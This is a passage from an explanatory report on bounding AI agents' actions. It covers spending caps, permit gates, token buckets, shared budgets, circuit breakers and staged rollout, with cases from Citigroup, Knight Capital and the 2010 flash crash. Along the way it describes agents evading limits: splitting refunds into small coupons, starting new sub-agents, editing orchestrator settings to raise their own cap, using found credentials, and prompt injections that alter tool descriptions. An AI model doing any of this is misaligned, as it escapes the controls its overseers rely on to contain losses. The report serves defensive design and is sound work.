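A call may also contain no amount. "Refund every order that includes this lamp" states only a condition, so the orchestrator must first find the matching orders and add up their prices. More orders may arrive between that measurement and the refund. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a gate, a program between the model and its tools, that accounts for such changes. The gate measures an action and issues a permit tied to the data it read. If that data has changed by the time the tool uses the permit, the permit is invalid, and the gate must measure the action again or run a safer one.

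Some tools accept commands as free text, which can hide the size of an action. In one of Chen's tests, a general-purpose tool carried a database command to delete a table. When the gate treated the call as an ordinary outside commitment, it estimated the possible loss at 230 units and allowed the call under a budget of 500. When it parsed the command and classified it as a deletion, it estimated the loss at 1,000 and blocked the call. A business that wants to cap deletions has to check the commands sent through every tool that can delete something, or keep general-purpose tools away from the agent.

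The argument also assumes that harm depends on size. If each unit of size can cause at most h of harm, an action within the cap c can cause at most h × c. For refunds, h is about one dollar lost per dollar sent. For virtual disks, h can be the loss of a whole company's data, as PocketOS found, so a cap on the number of disks would give little protection.

### Citigroup: 711 alerts and two hard limits

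On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators fined the company, and each published an account of what happened, titled *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of large financial firms.

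The trader was selling a basket, a group of shares traded together, and typed its value into the field for the number of units. The order-entry system turned this into orders for 349 stocks and checked them against two kinds of limit. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it.

The order set off 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The system listed them together in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader didn't notice the mistake and dismissed every soft warning, which was possible without scrolling. Two hard limits stopped $248 billion of the order. Another window then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

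The next system blocked seven more orders and passed the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that sells in small pieces over the day. Other controls then suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader discovered the error and cancelled everything about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, while an index of European stocks briefly fell just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. Relative to the intended sale, the amplification factor was about 7,700 for the order as entered and 24 for the completed sales.

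None of the 646 warnings stopped the trader. They appeared in a badly designed window that the trader had no practical way to read, so this was not a fair test of warnings in general. The last window, however, was readable. It showed a single figure, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader approved it.

The hard blocks worked, but Citigroup's London desk had them only for individual stocks, at $2 billion each, with no hard limit on the whole basket. The $444 billion basket covered 349 stocks, an average of $1.3 billion each, so a typical order in it was within the limit. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million per stock, but 349 orders of that size could still add up to $87 billion. According to the PRA, a hard limit on the basket's total would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

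The refund tool has the same weakness if the shop caps the refund per order instead of per call. A bulk call that refunds 10,000 orders at $60 each stays within a limit of $150 per order.

### The unit and the number

The best unit for a cap is one that increases with the damage and that the orchestrator can calculate in advance. Dollars suit a refund, rows suit a deletion, and recipients suit a mailing. A tool may need caps in two units. For example, ten thousand one-cent refunds total $100, which is within the $150 cap, but they would change every order on file.

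Actions are harder to measure when their cost continues after the call, as with the DN42 agent's server rentals. A cap on the hourly price would not have limited the bill. To limit the total, the orchestrator would also have to require an end time and multiply the hourly price by the number of hours.

A cap can be a fixed number or depend on the task. With a fixed cap of $150, the agent could still overpay the customer with the broken $60 order by $90. If the orchestrator instead caps the refund at the recorded price of order 4127, the refund can't exceed the authorised effect. This works only if an outsider can't change the recorded price or persuade the agent to name a more expensive order.

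A lower cap catches more mistakes but also interrupts more correct work. Suppose the shop makes 50 refunds a day, 2% of them above $150 and 60% above $50. A cap of $150 would interrupt one refund a day, and a cap of $50 would interrupt 30. The shop can calculate these percentages from its past refunds before choosing a cap.

Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that someone outside the team that develops the agent set and review the ceiling. A team responsible for customer satisfaction will hear about every refund that the ceiling delays, but may hear nothing about the losses it prevents. Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend a lower ceiling for an agent that acts on its own than for one that only drafts actions for a person to confirm.

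Even a well-chosen limit can become too high over time. The FCA found that Citigroup had raised one of its limits for suspending live orders at the start of the Covid pandemic, when markets were volatile, and then failed to review whether the new level was still effective. A temporary increase is safer if it expires automatically.

### What to do with an action over the cap

When an action exceeds the cap, the orchestrator can block it, shrink it, show a preview or pass it to a person. The table compares these options under a $150 cap for two refunds, a mistaken one of $600 for a $60 order and a correct one of $400.

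| Response | Mistaken refund of $600 | Correct refund of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No money leaves | The customer gets nothing until somebody steps in |
| Shrink to the cap | The customer gets $150, or $90 too much | The customer gets $150 and is still owed $250 |
| Preview, with the model free to continue | The result depends on whether the model notices | The refund probably goes through |
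| Pass to a person | The result depends on the reviewer | The refund goes through after a wait |

Shrinking an action to fit a limit is rarely a good choice. A mistaken action is still a mistake when it is smaller, and a correct refund becomes the wrong amount. Many actions also make no sense if only partly carried out. For example, an agent that deletes only the first 100 of 5,000 duplicate records leaves the database in a state that nobody requested.

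A preview shows what an action would change without making the change. It is useful when the size of the action isn't obvious, as with the lamp refunds, but if the model can continue regardless, the preview is only a warning. The mailbox agent in Shapira and colleagues' experiment had described the effect of a full reset before it ran the command.

Aldridge and Krawciw favour passing the action to a person because, they argue, either refusing or executing it automatically can harm the customer. Waiting for a person has drawbacks too, and sometimes there is a legal deadline. In the United States, a bank generally has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision after a customer disputes an electronic transfer, even if its reviewers have not reached the case.

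The orchestrator also needs a rule for when no reviewer is available. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends refusing the action in that case. If the orchestrator allowed the action instead, an agent working overnight without a reviewer would have no cap on the size of its actions.

### Keeping the limit out of the model's reach

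A cap written only in the model's instructions is a soft block, because the model can dismiss it. The same guidance recommends fixed rules in the tools rather than prompts for higher-risk actions.

A fixed rule also fails if the agent can bypass the code that applies it. An agent that can edit the orchestrator's settings can raise its own cap, and one that finds a payment credential in a file can send refunds without the orchestrator. In Chen's design, the model therefore never holds credentials. It can only propose actions, and the tools accept only permits from the gate.

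A refusal has to hold when the model tries again. Chen ran three models on two database tasks with a budget too small for the harmful actions. After the first refusal, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further actions that needed the gate's approval, depending on the model and task. The gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs. This was largely because no harmful action fitted the budget, but it also shows that repeated requests didn't weaken the gate. A person asked for the third time may be easier to persuade.

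### A fixed cap against a budgeted gate

Chen also compared a fixed cap with the gate in a customer service simulation. The gate gives each action a reserve, an estimate of its possible loss plus a safety margin, and allows the action only if the reserve fits within the remaining budget. The five scenarios included a routine refund, a refund with a fraud warning and a request to delete an account. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that ran, weighted so that more powerful actions count for more.

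| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Gate with a budget of 200 units | 40% | $42 |
| Gate with a budget of 400 units | 63% | $52 |
| Gate with a budget of 700 units | 77% | $147 |
| Gate with a budget of 1,000 units | 100% | $302 |

The fixed cap withheld a quarter of the agent's authority and reduced the loss by only 5%. The gate, with a budget of 700, released slightly more authority than the cap did and halved the loss.

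This is weak evidence against caps in general, because Chen tested one cap setting on five invented scenarios and chose the losses himself. The simulation counts a loss for refusing a legitimate request as well as for paying a fraudulent one, so a cap that stops both may save little. Still, the result illustrates that a cap cannot distinguish a fraudulent refund from an honest one of the same size.

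The gate also depends on a well-chosen budget. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs in which agents worked on a database. At budgets up to 6,250 units, no run deleted a table. At 6,500, 53% of runs did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. The reserve for deleting a table was about 6,400 units, so a small increase in the budget removed almost all the protection. A cap set just above the size of the worst action would fail in the same way.

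Aldridge and Krawciw's ceiling has even less evidence behind it. Their two simulations test other parts of their framework.

### Limits taken from the user's request

A shop can set one cap for all its refunds, but a single cap doesn't suit a general-purpose assistant that may buy both groceries and flights. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits from each request. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and writes rules, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the rules. An instruction planted in a web page can't raise the limit because the agent reads the page after the rules are in place.

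Du and colleagues tested the system on four collections of tasks with planted instructions. On the hardest, DTap, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Those results are for the whole system, which also restricts the agent's tools and tracks totals. In a separate test, Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time. The rules for single actions reduced successful attacks from 42.3% to 17.2% on DTap's telecom tasks and from 53.7% to 22.4% on AgentDyn, a collection of more open-ended tasks. When there was no attack, the rules reduced the share of tasks completed by three or four percentage points. Because they cover recipients and other values as well as sizes, these results don't isolate the effect of the size limits. For example, an attack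 that emails one file to a stranger breaks a rule about who can receive files but stays within any limit on the number of recipients.

Many requests don't state a limit. If a user writes "pay the attached invoice", the amount comes from the invoice, which an outsider wrote. RATION has fallback thresholds based on earlier runs of similar tasks, but they cover the number of tool calls, changes and tokens, not money. The user's usual payments to that supplier might provide a better limit.

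An attacker can also target the information the system trusts. When Du and colleagues optimised attacks against RATION, the attacks' success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mainly because they altered the tool descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

### Maximum amounts in payment protocols

Payment protocols can build a spending cap into the credential an agent pays with. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, each credential is single-use and specifies a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant and an expiry time. A $50 maximum would have stopped the plane ticket purchase in Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example, even though no software would have recognised the purchase as a mistake.

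In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, the buyer signs a mandate. If the buyer is present, the mandate covers a particular basket at a particular price, so the limit is exactly the purchase the buyer approved. If the agent shops while the buyer is away, the buyer signs conditions in advance, which can include a price limit.

In the first version of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for paying for individual web requests, the seller sets the `maxAmountRequired` field, so the field alone doesn't protect the buyer. The buyer's software has to compare that amount with its own maximum, or a dishonest seller can charge as much as the wallet holds.

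### Actions with no natural unit

An email's length and number of recipients are poor measures of the harm it can do. A message to a single customer can commit a company to a payment without going through a payment tool. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. Similarly, a one-line change to a settings file may correct a spelling mistake or open the company's network to the internet.

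Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that each institution score such actions on its own severity scale and apply the ceiling to the score. Chen's more detailed version has seven classes, based on whether an action moves money, binds an outsider or makes a change the agent can reverse. If an action doesn't fit the budget, the gate replaces it with a safer one.

| Class | Example for the shop | What the gate does if the action doesn't fit the budget |
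|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an order | Always allows it |
| Adding | Save an internal note | Always allows it |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon within the cap | Always allows it |
| Reversible change | Update an address | Records the proposed change without making it |
| Destructive change | Permanently delete an account | Logs the request |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Drafts it for a person to approve |
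| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Passes it to a person |

The gate classifies an action by its effect, not by the tool's name. In one test, an "archive" call set to permanently delete an account received the same class and reserve as an openly destructive call.

Classes are still a coarse measure. The refund agent emails the customer at the end of every normal run, and this routine confirmation falls in the same class as an email promising to pay $10,000. A ceiling low enough to stop the promise would also send every confirmation to a person for review. The shop could avoid this by having the email tool accept only an order number and fill in a fixed template. The agent then couldn't promise anything, and the shop would no longer need to judge the severity of free text.

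Severity scores also rank actions without measuring how much worse one is than another. A $100 refund is twice a $50 refund, but an action with a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 2. The scores can be used to require approval for anything above 3, but they can't show that this rule limits losses to a known sum.

### Attempts to measure impact in general

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, have tried to define impact without listing kinds of action in advance. The simplest measure counts the differences between the world before and after an action, but this count can be a poor guide to how much the action matters. Turning off a firewall may change one character in a file, while writing a routine log adds thousands. Moving a record to an archive can change as much data as deleting it, though only the deletion is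 hard to undo.

The count also includes changes that the agent didn't cause. If the refund agent had to keep the shop as close as possible to its state at nine o'clock, it would have a reason to stop customers from placing orders. A better method compares the shop's state with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues used that comparison in a measure called relative reachability, which they introduced in 2018. It counts lost options:

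d = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(0, ρ₀(x) − ρₐ(x))

S is the set of possible states of the world, and |S| is the number of states in it. For each state x, ρ₀(x) is how easily the agent could reach x after doing nothing, and ρₐ(x) is how easily it could reach x after the action, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent deletes the shop's only copy of its orders, it can no longer reach any state that includes those orders, so d is large. If the shop has a backup, d is small.

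Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers goals instead of states. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, from 2019. AUP subtracts a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could expect to achieve some other goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

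Suppose the only other goal is to answer customers' questions about their orders, and its value is 100 if the agent does nothing. Deleting the order file reduces the value to 0, so the penalty is λ × 100/100, or λ. Correcting a spelling mistake leaves the value at 100, so the penalty is 0. The vertical bars mean that AUP penalises gains as well as losses. If the agent picks up a credential with access to the whole shop, it can achieve many goals better than before, so AUP penalises it even if it never uses the credential.

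The original experiments with both measures used grid worlds, which are small simulated games. A 2020 follow-up on AUP, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, a larger game in which an agent can disturb growing patterns of cells. None of these experiments involved a language-model agent. To use either measure, the shop would need a good estimate of what the agent could still do after each possible action, and it has no simulator of its customers, suppliers and payment company. It could ask a language model for the estimate, but then the limit would depend on a model's judgement again.

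The orchestrator can capture part of the idea with a simpler check, confirming before a deletion that a recent backup exists where the same credential can't reach it. The minimum capacity that AWS set after its S3 outage works similarly.

### Large correct actions, tired reviewers and split actions

Some large actions are correct, such as a monthly payroll or the refunds after a product recall. For the recall, a person could approve a fixed list of orders and amounts, and the orchestrator could allow exactly those refunds until the end of the day. The ordinary cap would still apply to everything else. It would not limit the damage from a mistake in the list, so somebody has to check the list more carefully than a single refund.

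Blocking one part of a larger operation can itself cause a loss. The PRA describes an order from May 2018 in which Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange's limit of €20 million per order worked as intended and blocked both sides, but Citigroup's software had no procedure for handling an order that was too large. Staff split the purchase in two, but only the first part, for 2,000,000 shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. They didn't see until later that the sale had been rejected. The unmatched purchase raised the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

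Passing large actions to a person works only while that person pays attention. At a cap of $50, the shop's reviewer would see 30 refunds a day. If one in every 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer approves correct refunds for about a month before a wrong one appears, and by then approval may be a habit. The Singapore guidance, as LatticeFlow summarises it, suggests keeping requests short, matching the level of approval to the risk, and tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how long they take. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be inattentive, or the agent may rarely make mistakes, so the rejection rate alone can't show whether the reviewer is paying attention.

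An agent can also get past a cap by splitting one large action into many small ones. In Chen's tests, an early version of the gate refused a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons. An attacker could split an action on purpose, but a model might also do it in good faith after a refusal. RATION's refusals include the rule the agent broke, so a model given a $200 limit per transfer may reasonably try two transfers of $200.

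The $150 cap stops the refund agent's bulk call for $600,000, but the agent can easily split it and refund the 10,000 orders one at a time. The average refund is $60, so most of those calls will pass. Lowering the cap to $60 would hardly help, since many of the orders cost less than that. The cap does slow the loss, because 10,000 refunds at one call a second take almost three hours, and somebody might notice in that time. The shop also needs a limit on the total refunded to stop the loss even if nobody notices.

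## Limits on rate and on totals

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can act, and a cumulative budget restricts the total effect of its actions.

### The token bucket

A common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket, in which tokens are permits to act, not the fragments of text that a model reads. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r per hour until it is full. Each action uses up one permit. When the bucket is empty, the orchestrator refuses the next action or delays it.

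Over any period of length t, the number of actions that go ahead is at most

n(t) ≤ b + r × t

because the bucket holds at most b permits at the start of the period and gains at most r × t during it. The limit applies to every period, wherever it begins, which is an advantage over a counter that resets on the hour. With b = 20 and r = 30, the bucket admits at most 50 actions in any hour and 21 in any two minutes. A counter that allows 50 actions per clock hour could admit 50 at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00.

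If no action can cost more than the cap c, and the agent keeps acting for a stopping time T, the loss is at most

L ≤ c × (b + r × T)

The stopping time runs from the first harmful action until the agent stops. It includes the time to notice the problem, find someone with the authority to act, and cut off the agent's access.

Suppose the shop lowers its cap to $100 per refund, allows a burst of 20 refunds and a refill of 30 an hour, and needs two hours to stop a faulty agent. The agent can make at most 20 + 30 × 2 = 80 refunds, so the shop can lose at most $8,000. Without the bucket, an agent that made one refund a second could make 7,200 refunds in the same two hours.

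The burst accounts for $2,000 of that loss, and every hour of delay adds $3,000. If the fault begins at 8 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., the maximum rises to 380 refunds, or $38,000. The refill rate is also higher than this shop needs, since the shop makes about 50 refunds a day, or five an hour over a ten-hour day. With a refill of 10 an hour, the most it could lose overnight would be $14,000.

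### One count for all the agents

The calculation changes if the shop divides the work among ten sub-agents and gives each its own bucket. The maximum loss becomes

10 × $100 × (20 + 30 × 2) = $80,000

although every sub-agent stays within its limit. If all ten draw on one bucket, the maximum is still $8,000, however many sub-agents there are.

Separate buckets are even worse when an agent can start its own sub-agents. Each new sub-agent would get 20 more permits, so the total burst would have no limit. A model told that it has no permits left might reasonably hand the remaining refunds to a new sub-agent, without trying to evade the limit. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide to attacks on AI systems, recommends enforcing cumulative limits across a chain of tasks and mentions aggregate limits across the agents in a workflow.

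Some products already support this. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, lets designers define named budgets for an agent's cost, tokens and time. Several budgets can apply to one agent, and another can cover the whole run. The run stops when any of these budgets runs out.

Calls that arrive together can overshoot a shared budget. Suppose the shop has $100 left and ten sub-agents each request a $100 refund at the same moment. If the orchestrator reads the balance first and subtracts the refund later, it may read $100 for every request and approve all ten, so the shop pays $1,000. If each call can spend at most c, k simultaneous calls can overshoot the budget by up to (k − 1) × c.

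To prevent this, the orchestrator has to check the balance and subtract the sum in one indivisible step before the action runs. This is simple for a refund, because the amount is known in advance. The cost of a model call depends on the length of the reply, so the orchestrator has to reserve the most the call could cost and return the difference afterwards. This can delay legitimate work. If calls usually cost 5 cents but could cost $1, a $10 budget allows only ten at a time, although it would normally cover 200. If the payment company doesn't respond to a refund request, the orchestrator should keep the sum reserved, because the refund may have gone through.

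### Cumulative budgets

With a cumulative budget of B, the loss is at most

L ≤ min(B, c × (b + r × T))

so beyond a certain point the stopping time no longer matters. A budget of $5,000 a day would reduce the shop's maximum loss in two hours from $8,000 to $5,000. For the fault that runs from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., it would reduce the maximum from $38,000 to $10,000. The second figure is twice the daily budget because the count starts again at midnight.

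A limit on totals can stop an agent in time only if the count is current. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap on an API key can't stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run has finished. The owner of the DN42 agent had a similar problem, because Amazon's billing data can lag by a day. An orchestrator can keep its own running count, but that count includes only the calls that pass through the orchestrator.

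### Budgets that pass down a chain

An agent that delegates work also has to pass on a limit. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system in which a gateway outside the model checks every action against a budget, and proves a theorem about how far a compromised sub-agent can reach. Each resource x has a blast value between 0 and 1 for the damage that access to it could do. The resources within reach of agent i are

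BR(i) = {x in the agent's scope : blast(x) ≤ βmax(i) − βused(i)}

where βmax(i) is its ceiling and βused(i) is the amount already used. According to the theorem, BR(i) is always contained in BR(i − 1), so no agent can reach a resource that was beyond the agent that started it.

The proof assumes that a sub-agent's scope and ceiling can never exceed its parent's, and that the sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has used. Its remaining allowance is therefore no larger than its parent's. The proof also assumes that blast values are the same for every agent. Otherwise, a resource that was too dangerous for the parent might appear safe enough for the sub-agent.

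Suppose the shop's manager agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.3. It can reach the order file, with a blast value of 0.1, and the email tool, at 0.25, but not the customer database, at 0.6. The manager then starts a refund agent with a ceiling of 0.4. The refund agent inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.2 left and can reach only the order file.

The theorem also allows the reachable set to stay the same size from one agent to the next, so the protection depends on how much the shop takes away at each step. It also covers only a single chain. If the manager started ten refund agents and each kept its own copy of the count, the theorem would hold for each agent, but together they could use ten times the remaining allowance, which is the same problem as having ten separate buckets.

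Muruaga ran 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, and all had the expected outcome. These results show that the software follows its design in the cases its author thought of. Muruaga leaves a machine-checked proof to future work. The system's memory also covers only one session, so in another test, an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another got through. A budget that resets each session has the same gap.

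### A limit that the owner can calculate in advance

Before starting a run, an owner may want to know the most work it could involve. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove such a bound for a workflow made up of steps. In each step, an agent makes an attempt and a separate check, which the agent can't edit, decides whether the result is acceptable. Step v has a maximum of m_v attempts. If it uses them all without success, it may send the work back to an earlier step for repair, which restores the attempts of every step that has to run again. With at most R rounds of repair, the total number of attempts is at most

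A ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

A refund workflow with three steps, three attempts per step and two rounds of repair can make at most 27 attempts, because the first run and each repair round allow nine.

R must be a single count for the whole workflow. With a separate repair count for each step, two steps could send work back to each other forever while both still appeared to have repairs left. The count must also survive a crash, so the software reads it from a saved log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed that safeguard as a test, the run never ended.

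Limiting the number of attempts does not cap spending, because a single attempt can include many tool calls. The workflow therefore needs limits on tokens and time as well. A run can last up to W + G, where W is its declared time limit and G is the longest that a check can take. The software never cuts a check short, because an incomplete check gives no verdict. It also allows each check as much time as the run, so a run with a declared limit of one hour can take two.

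After proving their results, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own software did not enforce time limits. All 69 workflows in their catalogue declared one. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, but checked whether time had run out only between attempts. One workflow with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. It stopped only because of an undeclared limit in another part of the software.

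The fault had hidden a second one, which was that most of the time limits were too short for real agents. Of the 69 workflows, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each. Nobody noticed because the demonstration program used in testing needed only about 0.4 seconds per attempt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds. If the limit had worked from the start, a typical run would have had time for only one of its ten attempts, and somebody would probably have noticed. The researchers now check the clock during attempts and allow 90 seconds for each.

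### How many attempts to allow

The bound on attempts doesn't help an owner choose how many to allow. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for that choice. On each attempt, an agent may complete the task with probability s, stop safely with probability g, or do something outside its permission, which Bouke calls an escape, with probability e. Otherwise it tries again. If h = s + g + e and these probabilities stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

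F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

As K grows, this approaches e/h. An owner who tolerates a risk of ε, where ε is below e/h, can allow at most

Kmax = ⌊ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)⌋

attempts. The brackets mean rounding down. If ε is e/h or more, no number of attempts exceeds the tolerance.

The table applies the formula to three invented cases, all with a 0.1% chance of escape per attempt.

| Task | s | g | Escape within 100 attempts | Kmax for a 0.5% risk | Kmax for a 2% risk |
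|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 6 | No limit needed |
| Impossible | 0% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 5 | 25 |
| Impossible, and the agent never gives up | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 5 | 20 |

Under a strict limit, the risk is almost the same in all three cases, because the agent has little time to finish or give up. Under a loose limit, the risk depends heavily on whether the agent can do either. An agent that gives up readily is therefore safer, even if each of its attempts is just as risky.

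The limit also has to account for the number of agents. One agent with a possible task and six attempts has a 0.47% chance of an escape. If ten such agents work independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 4.6%.

An owner cannot currently estimate the probabilities from published tests. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that reported everything needed. The probabilities may also vary. An agent that knows it has two attempts left may take more risks than one that knows it has 20, and the formula would then give the wrong limit.

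### Circuit breakers

A token bucket slows a faulty agent but lets it continue, whereas a circuit breaker stops it once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Oracle distinguishes a budget, which defines how far a run may go, from a circuit breaker, which defines what the software must do when the run goes further. With only a budget, the software monitors the run but does not enforce the limit.

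A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but allows larger losses. If the shop's refunds arrive independently at an average of five an hour, a breaker that allows ten per clock hour and trips on the eleventh will give a false alarm about once every three days. If it allows 15, it will give a false alarm less than once a year, but a faulty agent working at full speed could lose the shop up to $1,500 before being stopped, instead of $1,000. The higher threshold seems better for the shop, because staff who see a false alarm twice a week will soon learn to ignore the breaker.

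In conventional software, a breaker often resets itself. After a pause it lets one trial call through, and if the call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. This suits an outage at the customer's bank, where the breaker would also prevent the 81 retries for one refund. After a surge of refunds, however, a person should reset the breaker. The payment company accepts any valid request, so a trial refund would succeed and the losses would start again.

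A breaker can also trip when an agent makes no progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues stop a step when several attempts in a row change nothing. In their tests, with the window set to three attempts, a worker that never made progress stopped after three instead of continuing to the maximum of ten. A similar rule might have stopped the accounting agent after a few failures on the same record. The rule depends on a reliable measure of progress. An earlier version of the software compared each attempt with the files as they were at the start of the run, so one early change made every later attempt look productive and the breaker could never trip.

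OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* covers budgets and circuit breakers for agents in section C9.1 of its orchestration chapter. The standard, now at version 1.0, lists requirements that an auditor can test, so a written policy is not enough. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, level 2 to production systems that deal with customers or personal data, and level 3 to critical infrastructure and similar cases. The refund agent would need to meet level 2.

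### Staged rollout

A large but legitimate job can go ahead as a staged rollout. The agent carries out a small part of it and starts the next, larger part only after somebody has checked the result. For a recall of 5,000 orders, the shop might refund 10, then 100, then 1,000, then the rest. If a fault doubled every refund, somebody would find it after the first stage, at a cost of about $600.

A small stage is much less likely than a large one to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects a fraction f of the orders, the chance that a stage of n randomly chosen orders includes no affected orders is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1% of orders, this chance is 90% for a stage of 10, 37% for a stage of 100 and 5% for a stage of 300. The shop also has to wait long enough for mistakes to show. A customer may complain the same day about receiving too little but never mention receiving too much.

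### Knight Capital: a limit with no connection to the orders

Automated trading firms have had to control fast software for decades. Knight Capital, then one of the largest stock traders in the United States, lacked several of these limits on 1 August 2012, when a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

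The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code for this purpose, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares already bought or sold for each order, and did not retest the old code. After the move, the old code could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers over several days. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on the old code. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started the old code, which kept sending out new orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. To fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, but this caused the old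 code to start on those too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) for over 397 million shares, or about 19,000 executions per order. The amplification factor would be lower compared with a normal run, because the router normally split an order into several trades.

Knight staged the installation but started using the flag on all the servers on the same morning, so no early stage would have revealed the fault in live trading.

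Knight also had a position limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but by the end the positions came to about $6.65 billion. Like the time limit in *Bounded Loops*, this limit was set but didn't stop anything. It wasn't connected to the router, and staff had to watch the positions on a screen that didn't display the limits.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block certain orders before they reach it. The controls must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset total for credit or capital, orders whose price or size is outside set limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The size limits can apply to single orders or to orders over a short period, so the rule covers per-action caps, rates and totals. The broker must control these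 checks itself and review them regularly. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under the rule.

### The flash crash: a limit that rose with the panic

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, highlights a fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm with a rate limit. The algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

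The limit of 9% of trading volume was looser than it sounds, because the sale itself created part of that volume. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. The extra volume raised the algorithm's limit, even though it did not mean that more people wanted to buy. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the company had once needed more than five hours to sell this many contracts.

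The feedback is easy to express. Suppose the algorithm sells s contracts a minute, each of which traders resell k times, and unrelated trading comes to V contracts a minute. The total volume is V + (1 + k)s. An algorithm that takes a share α of the total settles at

s = αV / [1 − α(1 + k)]

With α at 9% and no resales, the algorithm sells about 0.1V a minute. With five resales per contract, it sells 0.2V, and with ten it sells 9V. With more than ten, there is no steady rate, and the algorithm sells faster each minute until it has nothing left to sell. In practice, delays and a shortage of buyers would change these figures, but the limit would still rise when it should fall.

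A five-second pause helped to end the fall. The futures exchange automatically halted trading when further orders threatened to move the price too far. After the pause, prices steadied and began to recover. People still dispute how much of the crash this one sale caused, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the same market that day.

A shop could make the same mistake by limiting refunds to 5% of the messages it receives, because an attacker can raise the limit by sending more messages. A breaker that trips at three times the average of the past few hours has a similar weakness, since a slowly growing fault also raises the average. Relative limits are useful for a business whose normal volume changes, but they need a fixed ceiling.

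### Using up a limit on purpose

A shared limit gives an attacker a new target. If the shop's bucket refills at 30 permits an hour, anyone who can trigger 30 refunds an hour can leave none for other customers.

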